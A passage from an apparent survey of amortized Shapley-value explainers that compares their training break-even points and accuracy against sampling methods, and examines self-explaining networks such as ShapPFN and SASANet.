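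In general, a group that fixes $s$ of the other features, with $r$ of them visible, has the weight

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

The method keeps splitting the groups that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. In the worst case it ends up with every subset in a group of its own, but it finishes early when the network's output is constant or nearly linear within each group.

The next table gives median run times for marginal Shapley values of networks trained on three tabular datasets. "Within 10%" means the bounds are at most 10% of the network's output above and below their midpoint. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

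| Dataset | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | – | – |

Evaluating every subset one by one ran out of memory beyond about a million subsets, or 20 features. The new method handles more features, but if 60 features share the output, the average score is under 2% of it, so bounds within 10% can only confirm or reject the few largest scores. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, including the online news data, the method didn't find tight bounds.

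It did best on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, where it computed exact values for an 8 × 8 grid of image regions in 34 seconds. That network's output was constant over many subsets, which may not be true of larger networks. Running time also depends on the type of network. On one tabular dataset, exact values took 25 seconds for a fully connected network with ReLU units, 199 seconds for one with residual connections, and 670 seconds for one with tanh units. These networks are small, and none of the main experiments uses a transformer.

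Checking every prediction this way would lose the speed gained by amortization, so the bounds are better suited to auditing a tabular explainer. At 25 seconds each, exact values for 1,000 calibration inputs would take about seven hours to compute, and they would be enough to build conformal intervals without sampling noise in the references. If the explainer uses a surrogate that marks hidden features with a fixed value, the auditor would have to compute the bounds on the surrogate, because the explainer learned to predict the surrogate's Shapley values.

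## When does one forward pass repay the cost of training?

Checking or repairing a prediction uses up some of the computation that the explainer saves. Whether it still saves any overall depends on how much computation its training took and how many explanations people need before it goes out of date.

### The break-even point

Let $T$ be the cost of training, $s$ the cost of one explanation by the method the explainer replaces, and $e$ the cost of one run of the explainer. Explaining $n$ inputs costs $T+ne$ with the explainer and $ns$ without it, so the two are equal at

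$$n^*=\frac{T}{s-e}$$

Jethani and colleagues published run times for FastSHAP in 2021, measured on one Nvidia V100 card. Training took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes on ImageNette, and explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. The break-even columns below are calculated from these times.

| Method replaced | CIFAR-10, minutes per 1,000 images | Break-even, images | ImageNette, minutes per 1,000 images | Break-even, images |
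|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,530 | 1,090 | 135 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.39 | 130,000 | 6.01 | 25,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 800,000 | 0.92 | 170,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 2 million | 0.30 | 560,000 |

So FastSHAP soon pays off for someone who would otherwise run KernelSHAP, and almost never for someone who is content with GradCAM.

The 694 minutes most likely include training the surrogate. Jethani and colleagues say their training times cover the surrogate, the explainer or both, and they list 362 minutes for KernelSHAP on the surrogate, which needs no explainer. That would leave 332 minutes for the explainer. If the 694 minutes were for the explainer alone, the break-even points against KernelSHAP would rise to about 2,330 and 200 images. For someone who would otherwise run KernelSHAP on the surrogate, and so needs the surrogate anyway, the break-even points fall to 720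 and 125.

The KernelSHAP times are a bigger source of doubt. They work out to 27 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 65 on ImageNette, although the network, image size and number of evaluations are the same. FastSHAP's explainer, a slightly shortened copy of that network, takes 2.4 milliseconds per image, and at that speed 2,440 evaluations would take about 6 seconds. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) repeated the comparison on a newer card, an Nvidia A6000. KernelSHAP took 5.9 and 7.9 seconds per image, while FastSHAP's training took 723 and 114 minutes, close to the original times. These figures put the break-even points at about 7,350 images on CIFAR-10 and 865 on ImageNette, five to six times the earlier ones.

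### Comparing with a sampler of equal quality

A break-even point is meaningful only if the two methods give explanations of similar quality. The text explainer of Yang and colleagues shows how much the choice of sampler matters. It needs 5,000 Yelp labels for good accuracy, which take about 255 GPU-hours to compute at 184 seconds each. The trained explainer then takes at most 0.05 seconds per review, and its rank correlation with the references is 0.61.

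| Sampler replaced | Rank correlation | Seconds per review | Break-even, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 3.5 | 270,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.51 | 33 | 27,500 |
| 3 random orders | 0.60 | 22 | 41,800 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.70 | 123 | 7,450 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 184 | 5,000 |

The explainer is most fairly compared with sampling three random orders, which is about as accurate. KernelSHAP with 200 samples is hard to beat on compute, but its rankings change from run to run. The low figures in the last two rows come from samplers that are more accurate than the explainer, so someone who needs that accuracy can't save compute by switching to the explainer.

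The break-even point of 41,800 explanations hardly depends on the hardware. Each label averages 25 orders and an explanation of matching quality averages three, so 5,000 labels take as much compute as about 41,700 such explanations on any card. If labels from three orders trained an equally good explainer, the break-even point would fall to about 5,000. Yang and colleagues suggest looking for labels that take less compute to produce. The 0.61 comes from training on all 20,000 reviews, however, and counting all those labels raises the break-even point to about 167,000.

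### What the training time leaves out

Training ViT Shapley takes the equivalent of about 34 million classifier runs, over 100 epochs and 9,469 images. Covert and colleagues count 32 surrogate runs per image in each epoch, plus the equivalent of about 3.65 for the explainer's own training step. Paired KernelSHAP needs about 40,000 evaluations to match the explainer on one image. The next table includes what a single training time omits.

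| Costs counted so far | Classifier runs | Break-even against 40,000 evaluations | Break-even against the default 2,440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the explainer | 34 million | 840 images | 13,800 images |
| Also the surrogate, 50 epochs | 35 million | 880 | 14,400 |
| Also five more explainer designs | 204 million | 5,100 | 84,000 |
| Also 100 converged references | 234 million | 5,850 | 96,000 |

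Tuning is the largest item. The third row assumes a full training run for each of the six designs that ViT Shapley's developers compared on ImageNette. For text, Yang and colleagues also needed an extensive search for settings before their three-day FastSHAP run.

The last row uses 300,000 evaluations per reference, the smallest number reported. At the reported times, computing a hundred references took one GPU 50 to 200 hours. Measuring the average error with two noisy labels per test image takes far less compute. Yang and colleagues used more than 2,000 GPU-hours to test how stable the samplers were, about eight times as much as 5,000 labels took.

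Break-even calculations can also leave out the number of graphics cards. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents AHA, an image explainer that learns to score well on the deletion and insertion tests and doesn't use Shapley values. The paper reports break-even points of about 1,200, 14,000 and 19,000 images against three slower methods. These figures are based on 4.5 hours of training, but the training used four cards. If the slower methods ran on one card, counting card-hours makes the break-even points four times as high, at about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000 images.

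The number of classes can affect both training time and the time saved per image. FastSHAP's image explainer outputs 196 scores per class, so with 1,000 classes it has to learn 196,000 scores per image from the same training set. This adds little arithmetic because only the last layer grows, but these timings don't show how much longer such an explainer would have to train. KernelSHAP gets all the classes from the same evaluations, whereas GradCAM needs a separate backward pass for each class. If someone wanted explanations for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, FastSHAP could break even with GradCAM after roughly 200,000 images instead of 2 million.

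Retraining matters most when the explained model changes often, because each version needs its own explainer, which has to reach the break-even point before the model changes again. With a break-even point of 7,350 images, a team that replaces its classifier every week would need to explain more than 1,000 images a day.

Keeping the old explainer after fine-tuning the classifier is risky. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every photograph of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared in its explanations only after they refined each one with a few gradient steps through the new classifier. Three such steps take about half a second per image, compared with 0.016 seconds for the explainer alone.

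### LightningSHAP

About half of FastSHAP's training time goes into the surrogate. Napolitano and Cagliero remove that stage by training one network to do both jobs. For an input $x$, LightningSHAP outputs a score for each feature and class. To estimate the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ are known, it adds up their scores and applies a softmax over the classes. The loss has four terms:

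1. the KL divergence between the classifier's output on the whole input and the estimate for a random subset;
2. FastSHAP's squared error, with the network's own estimate in place of the surrogate's output;
3. the squared difference between each feature's normalized score and the estimated effect of showing that feature alone;
4. the squared difference between the classifier's output and the estimate for the full set of features.

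This saves computation because a single run of the network gives an estimate for every subset, but it loses the guarantee behind FastSHAP. A surrogate learns conditional expectations because it receives only the visible features. LightningSHAP computes its scores from the whole input, so its estimate for a subset can depend on features that should be hidden. The third term also pushes the scores away from the exact values whenever features interact. In the spam game, it favours scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over the exact 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The paper's theoretical comparison doesn't rule out large errors, because it adds up signed errors over the features, and these can cancel.

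The case for LightningSHAP is therefore empirical. Napolitano and Cagliero trained it on ten tabular datasets to explain a small neural network. The errors below are average distances from exact or converged Shapley values.

| Dataset (training rows) | Training, FastSHAP | Training, LightningSHAP | Error, FastSHAP | Error, LightningSHAP | Error, GradientSHAP | Error, permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
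| Diabetes (491) | 66 s | 98 s | 0.127 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Credit (19,200) | 1,847 s | 720 s | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Jannis (18,458) | 2,572 s | 1,684 s | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.091 | 0.012 |
| Census (20,838) | 1,723 s | 911 s | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Click (25,566) | 2,113 s | 1,238 s | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

LightningSHAP had a lower error than FastSHAP on all ten tables. It trained in 35% to 61% less time on eight of them but took about 50% longer on the two smallest. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, it cut training time by 30% and 54%, with inclusion and exclusion scores similar to FastSHAP's. The image version needed its own tuning, with one loss term switched off and two others scaled up by factors of 10 and 100.

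Permutation sampling was more than ten times as accurate as LightningSHAP on every table. Part of that gap may come from the removal rule, since the converged references use marginal removal, which averages over rows of background data, and neither explainer learns marginal values.

LightningSHAP's advantage over GradientSHAP is less clear. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from the model's gradients, needs no training, and had a lower error than LightningSHAP on five of the ten tables. On the census data, LightningSHAP's total time, including training, falls below GradientSHAP's after about 24,000 rows if the published run times are per row, and after 24 million if they are per 1,000 rows. The paper's text says they are per 1,000 rows, but its claim that LightningSHAP takes the least total time of any method after a few tens of thousands of rows fits only if they are per row.

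Napolitano and Cagliero also simulated a model that changes often, an intrusion detector retrained every day on network traffic from 1999. LightningSHAP was more accurate than FastSHAP on all seven days and reduced cumulative training and explanation time by up to 70%. Permutation sampling again had less than a tenth of LightningSHAP's error. Sampling would be the better choice for a security analyst who looks at a few dozen alerts a day.

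### Other ways to train for less

The simplest way to reduce training computation is to use fewer masked inputs per step. Schinagl and colleagues halved the number of masking steps, which shortened training from 4.5 hours to 2 and lowered quality slightly. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) builds an explainer into a transformer classifier and copies the surrogate's weights into it. It trains with 16 masks per image, compared with 32 for ViT Shapley. In data valuation, *Fast-DataShapley* replaces some new evaluations with averages of values from earlier training rounds.

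*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) instead fits a surrogate with a factorized form, whose exact Shapley values can be computed with a number of evaluations proportional to the number of features. The paper reports explanations 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at comparable accuracy on tabular regression models. Each surrogate is trained for a group of nearby inputs, so the method saves computation overall only when many of the inputs to be explained lie close together.

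Some recent work avoids training a separate explainer for each model. Alkhatib and colleagues have the predictor itself output the scores. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) adds a stored change of weights to an existing classifier.

### Which uses repay the training

A hospital that runs an X-ray classifier on 200 images a day and wants every one explained needs 73,000 explanations a year. That is far more than the 5,850 that ViT Shapley needed to make up for the computation used in training, including tuning and validation. If the hospital replaces the classifier every month, each version's explainer handles only about 6,000 images and saves little computation. This comparison assumes that the hospital wants Shapley values and would otherwise estimate them by sampling,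 to the same quality.

When a user is waiting for the answer, speed alone can justify training the network. Running 40,000 evaluations per image in parallel would take about 24,000 cards to match ViT Shapley's 10 milliseconds.

Sampling is better than training an explainer for a few hundred inputs, a model still in development, or a single contested decision. If a rejected loan application has 12 features, computing its exact Shapley values takes only 4,096 model evaluations. For one disputed X-ray, four minutes of sampling matches the explainer's accuracy, and about an hour reduces the error to a quarter of the explainer's.

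## Can one network explain many datasets, or explain itself?

Most of the explainers described so far work for one model, with one set of features and one input size. A bank with ten models on ten tables needs ten explainers, and each goes out of date when its model changes. Recent methods loosen these restrictions. OperatorSHAP accepts inputs of any size. ExplainerPFN scores features in tables it has never trained on. SASANet, ViaSHAP and ShapPFN drop the separate explainer and compute their predictions from their own feature scores.

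### Physical fields on any grid

Engineers use networks called neural operators to predict physical fields such as temperature or air speed. A neural operator might learn to predict the temperature along a rod a moment from now, and the same network accepts the current temperatures at 128 points or at 1,024. A FastSHAP explainer can't adapt this way because it has a fixed number of outputs, and if each grid point is a feature, halving the spacing along the rod doubles the number of features. In simulations of air flowing past a cylinder, the cylinder's position changes from one simulation to the next and the grid points move with it, so the 57th point is in a different place each time.

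*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) treats every location in space as a player. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley had already shown how to divide credit among infinitely many players. Their solution, the Aumann–Shapley value, is here a density over space, and a region's credit is the integral of that density over the region.

Suppose that infinitely many tiny players arrive in random order. Once a fraction $t$ of them has arrived, almost exactly that fraction of every region is present. Write $a_i$ for the share of region $i$ that is present, and $f(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ for the change in the model's output. The credit for region $i$ is then the average effect of adding a little more of it:

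$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

For example, let the output be $a^2b$, where $a$ is the visible share of the rod's left half and $b$ the visible share of its right half. If each half is one player, the output is zero unless both are visible, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Cutting the left half into two cells lowers the right half's value to 0.417, and cutting it into four lowers the value to 0.375. As the number of cells grows, the values approach the Aumann–Shapley values, which are $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=1/3$ for the right half and 2/3 for the left.

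The same formula defines integrated gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. So for a smooth model on a fine grid, anyone with access to gradients can get nearly the same answer without training an explainer.

OperatorSHAP's training loop adapts FastSHAP's:

1. Draw a field on some grid, and a query point, which is the location whose prediction needs explaining.
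2. Run the explainer, itself a neural operator, on the field. An extra input channel marks the query point with a small bump. The output is a density.
3. Integrate the density over each grid cell to get one score per cell, and normalize by giving each cell a part of the efficiency gap in proportion to its area.
4. Draw a random subset of cells, set the rest to a baseline (usually zero), run the explained model, and reduce FastSHAP's squared error.

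Each one-dimensional training field has one fixed resolution, ranging from 8 to 1,024 points across the dataset. The loss targets the ordinary Shapley values for the current grid, which approach the density only as the grid gets finer.

### How accurate is OperatorSHAP?

Stiller and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated datasets with regular grids and two with irregular meshes. The table shows the median correlation with a long reference run for some of these datasets. The Burgers equation describes steepening waves, and the Allen–Cahn equation describes two substances separating. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR, the regression-adjusted sampler from 2025, used two evaluations per cell, with a minimum of 1,024.

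| Dataset | Cells | RegressionMSR | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.596 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.910 | 0.136 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
| Allen–Cahn | 1,024 | 0.621 | 0.071 | 0.953 | 0.654 |
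| Air flow round a wing | 64 | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.727 | 0.737 |

KernelSHAP's collapse at 1,024 cells is weak evidence against the method, because 2,048 evaluations are barely enough to fit 1,023 free scores. On the shallow-water data with 256 cells, KernelSHAP fit the model's outputs as well as OperatorSHAP did after about 2,048 evaluations, but it took about 950 times as long.

Integrated gradients is the more serious competitor. It matched or beat OperatorSHAP on most of the regular grids, and where the two fit the model equally well, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation. OperatorSHAP therefore saves little time per explanation, given that it takes three to nine hours to train. It has a clearer advantage when explaining a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the prediction is closer to the full-input prediction than to the baseline prediction. The gradient of such an outcome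 is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients gives every cell a score of zero. For this kind of outcome on the Burgers data with 256 cells, OperatorSHAP's correlation with the reference was 0.975, while neither sampler reached 0.2 with 1,024 evaluations.

To test transfer between grids, Stiller and colleagues left one resolution out of training and evaluated the explainer on it. On the Burgers data, this made no difference for either the 256-cell or the 1,024-cell grid. On two-dimensional heat data, leaving out the 256-cell grid lowered the correlation from 0.993 to 0.980. Leaving out the finest grid, with 1,024 cells, lowered it from 0.929 to 0.793 and nearly doubled the error. The explainer therefore handles grids between the sizes it trained on better than it handles finer grids.

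The explainer describes the model, even where the model departs from the physics. In one test, a wave travels along a line without changing shape, so the value at any point comes from a single location upstream, which should get all the credit. The explainer highlighted that location but gave the query point itself an even higher score. Stiller and colleagues trace this to the explained model's skip connections, which pass the input at each point directly to the output.

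The choice of baseline affects these explanations as much as it does for tabular data. In a simulation of water seeping through rock, setting a cell's permeability to zero blocks the flow, while setting it to the average lets water through. The reference values under the two baselines had a correlation of −0.24, so the same prediction gets very different explanations, and each baseline needs its own explainer.

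OperatorSHAP removes the restriction on input size but still needs a new explainer for each explained model. Training becomes worthwhile after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the dataset and the sampler it replaces. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many before the model changes.

### Explaining a model without running it

A regulator may have a table of past loan applications and the scores a lender's model gave them, but be unable to submit new applications to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) trains one network for such cases. From the table and the recorded scores, the network estimates Shapley values for every row. It needs no training on the new table, no access to the lender's model and no example explanations.

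ExplainerPFN adapts TabPFN, the pretrained transformer that can also estimate conditional expectations for missing features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained ExplainerPFN only on synthetic data. For each task, they generated a table from a random causal graph, trained a small neural network to predict one column, and computed that network's Shapley values with the SHAP software. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the network's inputs and predictions alone. For each Shapley value, it outputs a probability distribution and uses the mean as its estimate.

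However, recorded predictions can't always determine the Shapley values. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the models $x_1$ and $2x_1-x_2$ make identical predictions on the data, but their marginal Shapley values for an input where both features equal 1 are (1, 0) and (2, −1). If the training tasks contained equally many models of each kind, the best estimate would be the average, (1.5, −0.5), which is wrong for both. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and say that their method recovers the most plausible attribution given its training tasks, rather than any particular model's values. They call this "true to the data".

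That label fits conditional Shapley values better. These depend only on the model's outputs on real inputs, so each feature gets a value of one half under both models in the example. Fonseca and Stoyanovich define Shapley values with conditional expectations, but the SHAP software normally uses marginal removal. If it used marginal removal here, ExplainerPFN learned averages of marginal values, which can be far from the conditional ones, as the example shows.

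Anyone with enough of a model's recorded predictions can also explain it by training a surrogate, which needs only real inputs and the model's outputs for them, and estimating conditional values from the surrogate. TabPFN can estimate them from the same records without training. Fonseca and Stoyanovich overlook both options when they say that no existing explainer works in this setting, and their main experiments don't compare against either.

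The tests compare ExplainerPFN with small models that learn from 2 to 10 example explanations of the model being explained. They use random forests on 11 public tabular datasets, with exact SHAP values as the reference. The table gives each method's median correlation with the reference across the datasets.

| Method | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN | 0.44 | – | – | – |
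| TabPFN | – | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | – | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Small neural network | – | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

ExplainerPFN does about as well as a random forest trained on ten explanations. Its correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across the datasets, and it beat every competitor on three of them. With two examples, no method in the paper's table had a correlation above 0.42 on any dataset, which contradicts the paper's claim that two examples are enough for accurate explanations.

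A median correlation of 0.44 is low for a decision about one person. In a four-feature case study of public health insurance in Alabama, the correlation was 0.32. The signs of the scores mostly agreed with SHAP, but ExplainerPFN overestimated the contribution of age. With access to the model, one could compute exact values from just 16 subsets of features. Accuracy falls as the number of features grows.

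Fonseca and Stoyanovich correct the raw scores in several steps, one of which, normalization, makes each row's scores add up to the right total. On synthetic data, normalization alone lowered the correlation with the true values, while all the steps together raised it. Normalization can't increase the squared error, but it can lower the correlation across rows because it adds a different amount to each row's scores.

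### Predictions built from feature scores

A network could also explain its own predictions. ViaSHAP estimates Shapley values and sums them to make each prediction. Alkhatib and colleagues built one version from ordinary layers and another from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shapes of its activation functions. They report that the Kolmogorov–Arnold version predicts about as well as the best existing methods for tabular data.

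ShapPFN, from Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, extends this idea to a network that works on new tables without retraining. Like TabPFN, it takes in labelled example rows together with the rows to predict. Its prediction is

$$f(x)=\text{base}+\sum_{j}\phi_j(x)$$

where the base is one number for the whole table and $\phi_j(x)$ is the score of feature $j$. The training loss combines the usual prediction error with a Shapley term. To compute the Shapley term, one picks a random subset of features, fills in the others from a few random rows, and averages the network's predictions. The term is the squared difference between this average and the base plus the scores of the chosen features, with KernelSHAP's weights. It is FastSHAP's loss with the network as both the explainer and the explained model.

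SASANet, by Sun and colleagues, has two parts. The first takes in the features in a random order and predicts how much each one adds, given those before it. Training pushes its running total to match the label as closely as possible at every step, so it learns to predict from any subset of features. The second takes in the features without an order and learns, by squared error, to output the average amount each one adds across orders. The final prediction is the sum of these averages plus a constant.

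The second part learns by the same regression on noisy labels as in stochastic amortization, except that the labels come from within the network.

### Are the scores exact?

All three networks compute the prediction by adding the scores to a constant, so the sum is always exact. This doesn't guarantee that the scores are Shapley values, since wrong scores can have the same sum. Shapley values must sum to the prediction minus the network's average prediction, so ShapPFN's scores have the correct total only if its learned base equals that average, and nothing enforces this exactly.

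Sena and Azevedo tested how much the architecture contributes by training the same network without the Shapley term. They compared this network's scores with KernelSHAP's values for the network's predictions on 14 datasets with at most ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to cover every subset of features.

| Network | $R^2$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ShapPFN with the Shapley term | 0.963 | 0.954 |
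| Same network without it | 0.179 | 0.687 |

Nearly all the agreement comes from the loss, so the agreement can fail where training is poor, as it did for ViaSHAP on the dataset with 220 features.

Sun and colleagues prove a stronger result for SASANet, but only at convergence. Its scores equal the Shapley values of its own output if the first part of the network gives the same total for every feature order. They show that perfect training leads to this, assuming a flexible enough network and enough random orders. In their experiments, the trained networks' scores were close to sampled Shapley values.

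Exact Shapley values can still be useless. Sun and colleagues point out that a network might output zero whenever any feature is missing. The last feature added would then always get all the credit, so averaging over orders would give every feature the same Shapley value. These values would be correct for that network but would not show which features matter. SASANet avoids this by also training the network to predict the label from partial inputs.

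ShapPFN computes explanations much faster than sampling does, taking 0.06 seconds on average to score 50 rows, against 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Two datasets that took 2,414 and 4,016 seconds account for much of KernelSHAP's average. The geometric mean speedup was 1,364-fold, and the speedup on the simplest tables was about 100-fold. Sena and Azevedo left wide tables out of the comparison because KernelSHAP became too slow on them.

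### What does self-explanation cost in accuracy?

Unlike FastSHAP, a self-explaining network can lower its Shapley loss by making its own predictions more additive. In the spam game, a network that outputs exact Shapley values still has a loss of 0.027 because the first two words interact. The loss would fall to zero if the network scored each of these words 0.35 alone and the pair 0.7, but a message with only the first word would then score 0.35 instead of 0.2. The Shapley term therefore favours models with weak interactions, which may predict less accurately.

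The tuning runs for ShapPFN fit this account. Sena and Azevedo measured prediction quality by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Raising the weight of the Shapley term from 1 to 10 lowered ROC-AUC from 0.829 to 0.798 without improving the explanations. A weight of 50 lowered it to 0.777 and made the explanations worse.

At the chosen weight, ShapPFN averaged 0.848 across 45 datasets, the same as a network of similar design that Sena and Azevedo trained without feature scores. Each network did better on some datasets. On satellite data for detecting diseased trees, ShapPFN scored 0.852 and the comparison network 0.927, while on a credit dataset ShapPFN scored 0.822 and the comparison network 0.762.

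The full-sized TabPFN reached 0.872, and a random forest reached 0.851. The forest is a strong alternative for fast explanations of a small table, because TreeSHAP quickly computes exact Shapley values for decision trees. ShapPFN's advantage is that it needs no training on the new table.

SASANet also predicted nearly as well as ordinary models. The next table gives its average precision (higher is better) on three classification tasks. The neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds the outputs, so it can't represent interactions between features.

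| Task | Boosted trees | Ordinary neural network | Neural additive model | SASANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.657 | 0.686 |
| Particle collisions | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.790 | 0.884 |
| Card fraud | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.812 |

SASANet came second on all three tasks. Its large lead over the additive model on the collision data shows that a network that adds up scores can still use interactions, as long as each score can depend on all the features. On a regression task with insurance data, its error was about 3% higher than that of the boosted trees and the ordinary network.

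### A model already in use

None of this explains a model that is already deployed. A hospital that switched to a self-explaining network would have to validate a new model, and the explanations would describe that model, not the old one. It could train the new network to copy the old one's predictions, but the explanations would still describe the copy. Giving ShapPFN the old model's predictions as labels would have the same problem.

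AutoGnothi, the method in *Gnothi Seauton*, is better suited to this case. It freezes a trained transformer and adds a small branch that predicts Shapley values from the transformer's internal vectors. Freezing the weights leaves the transformer's predictions unchanged, and one run gives both the prediction and the explanation. The branch still has to learn its scores from masked inputs, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a separate explainer, and a new version of the transformer needs a new branch.
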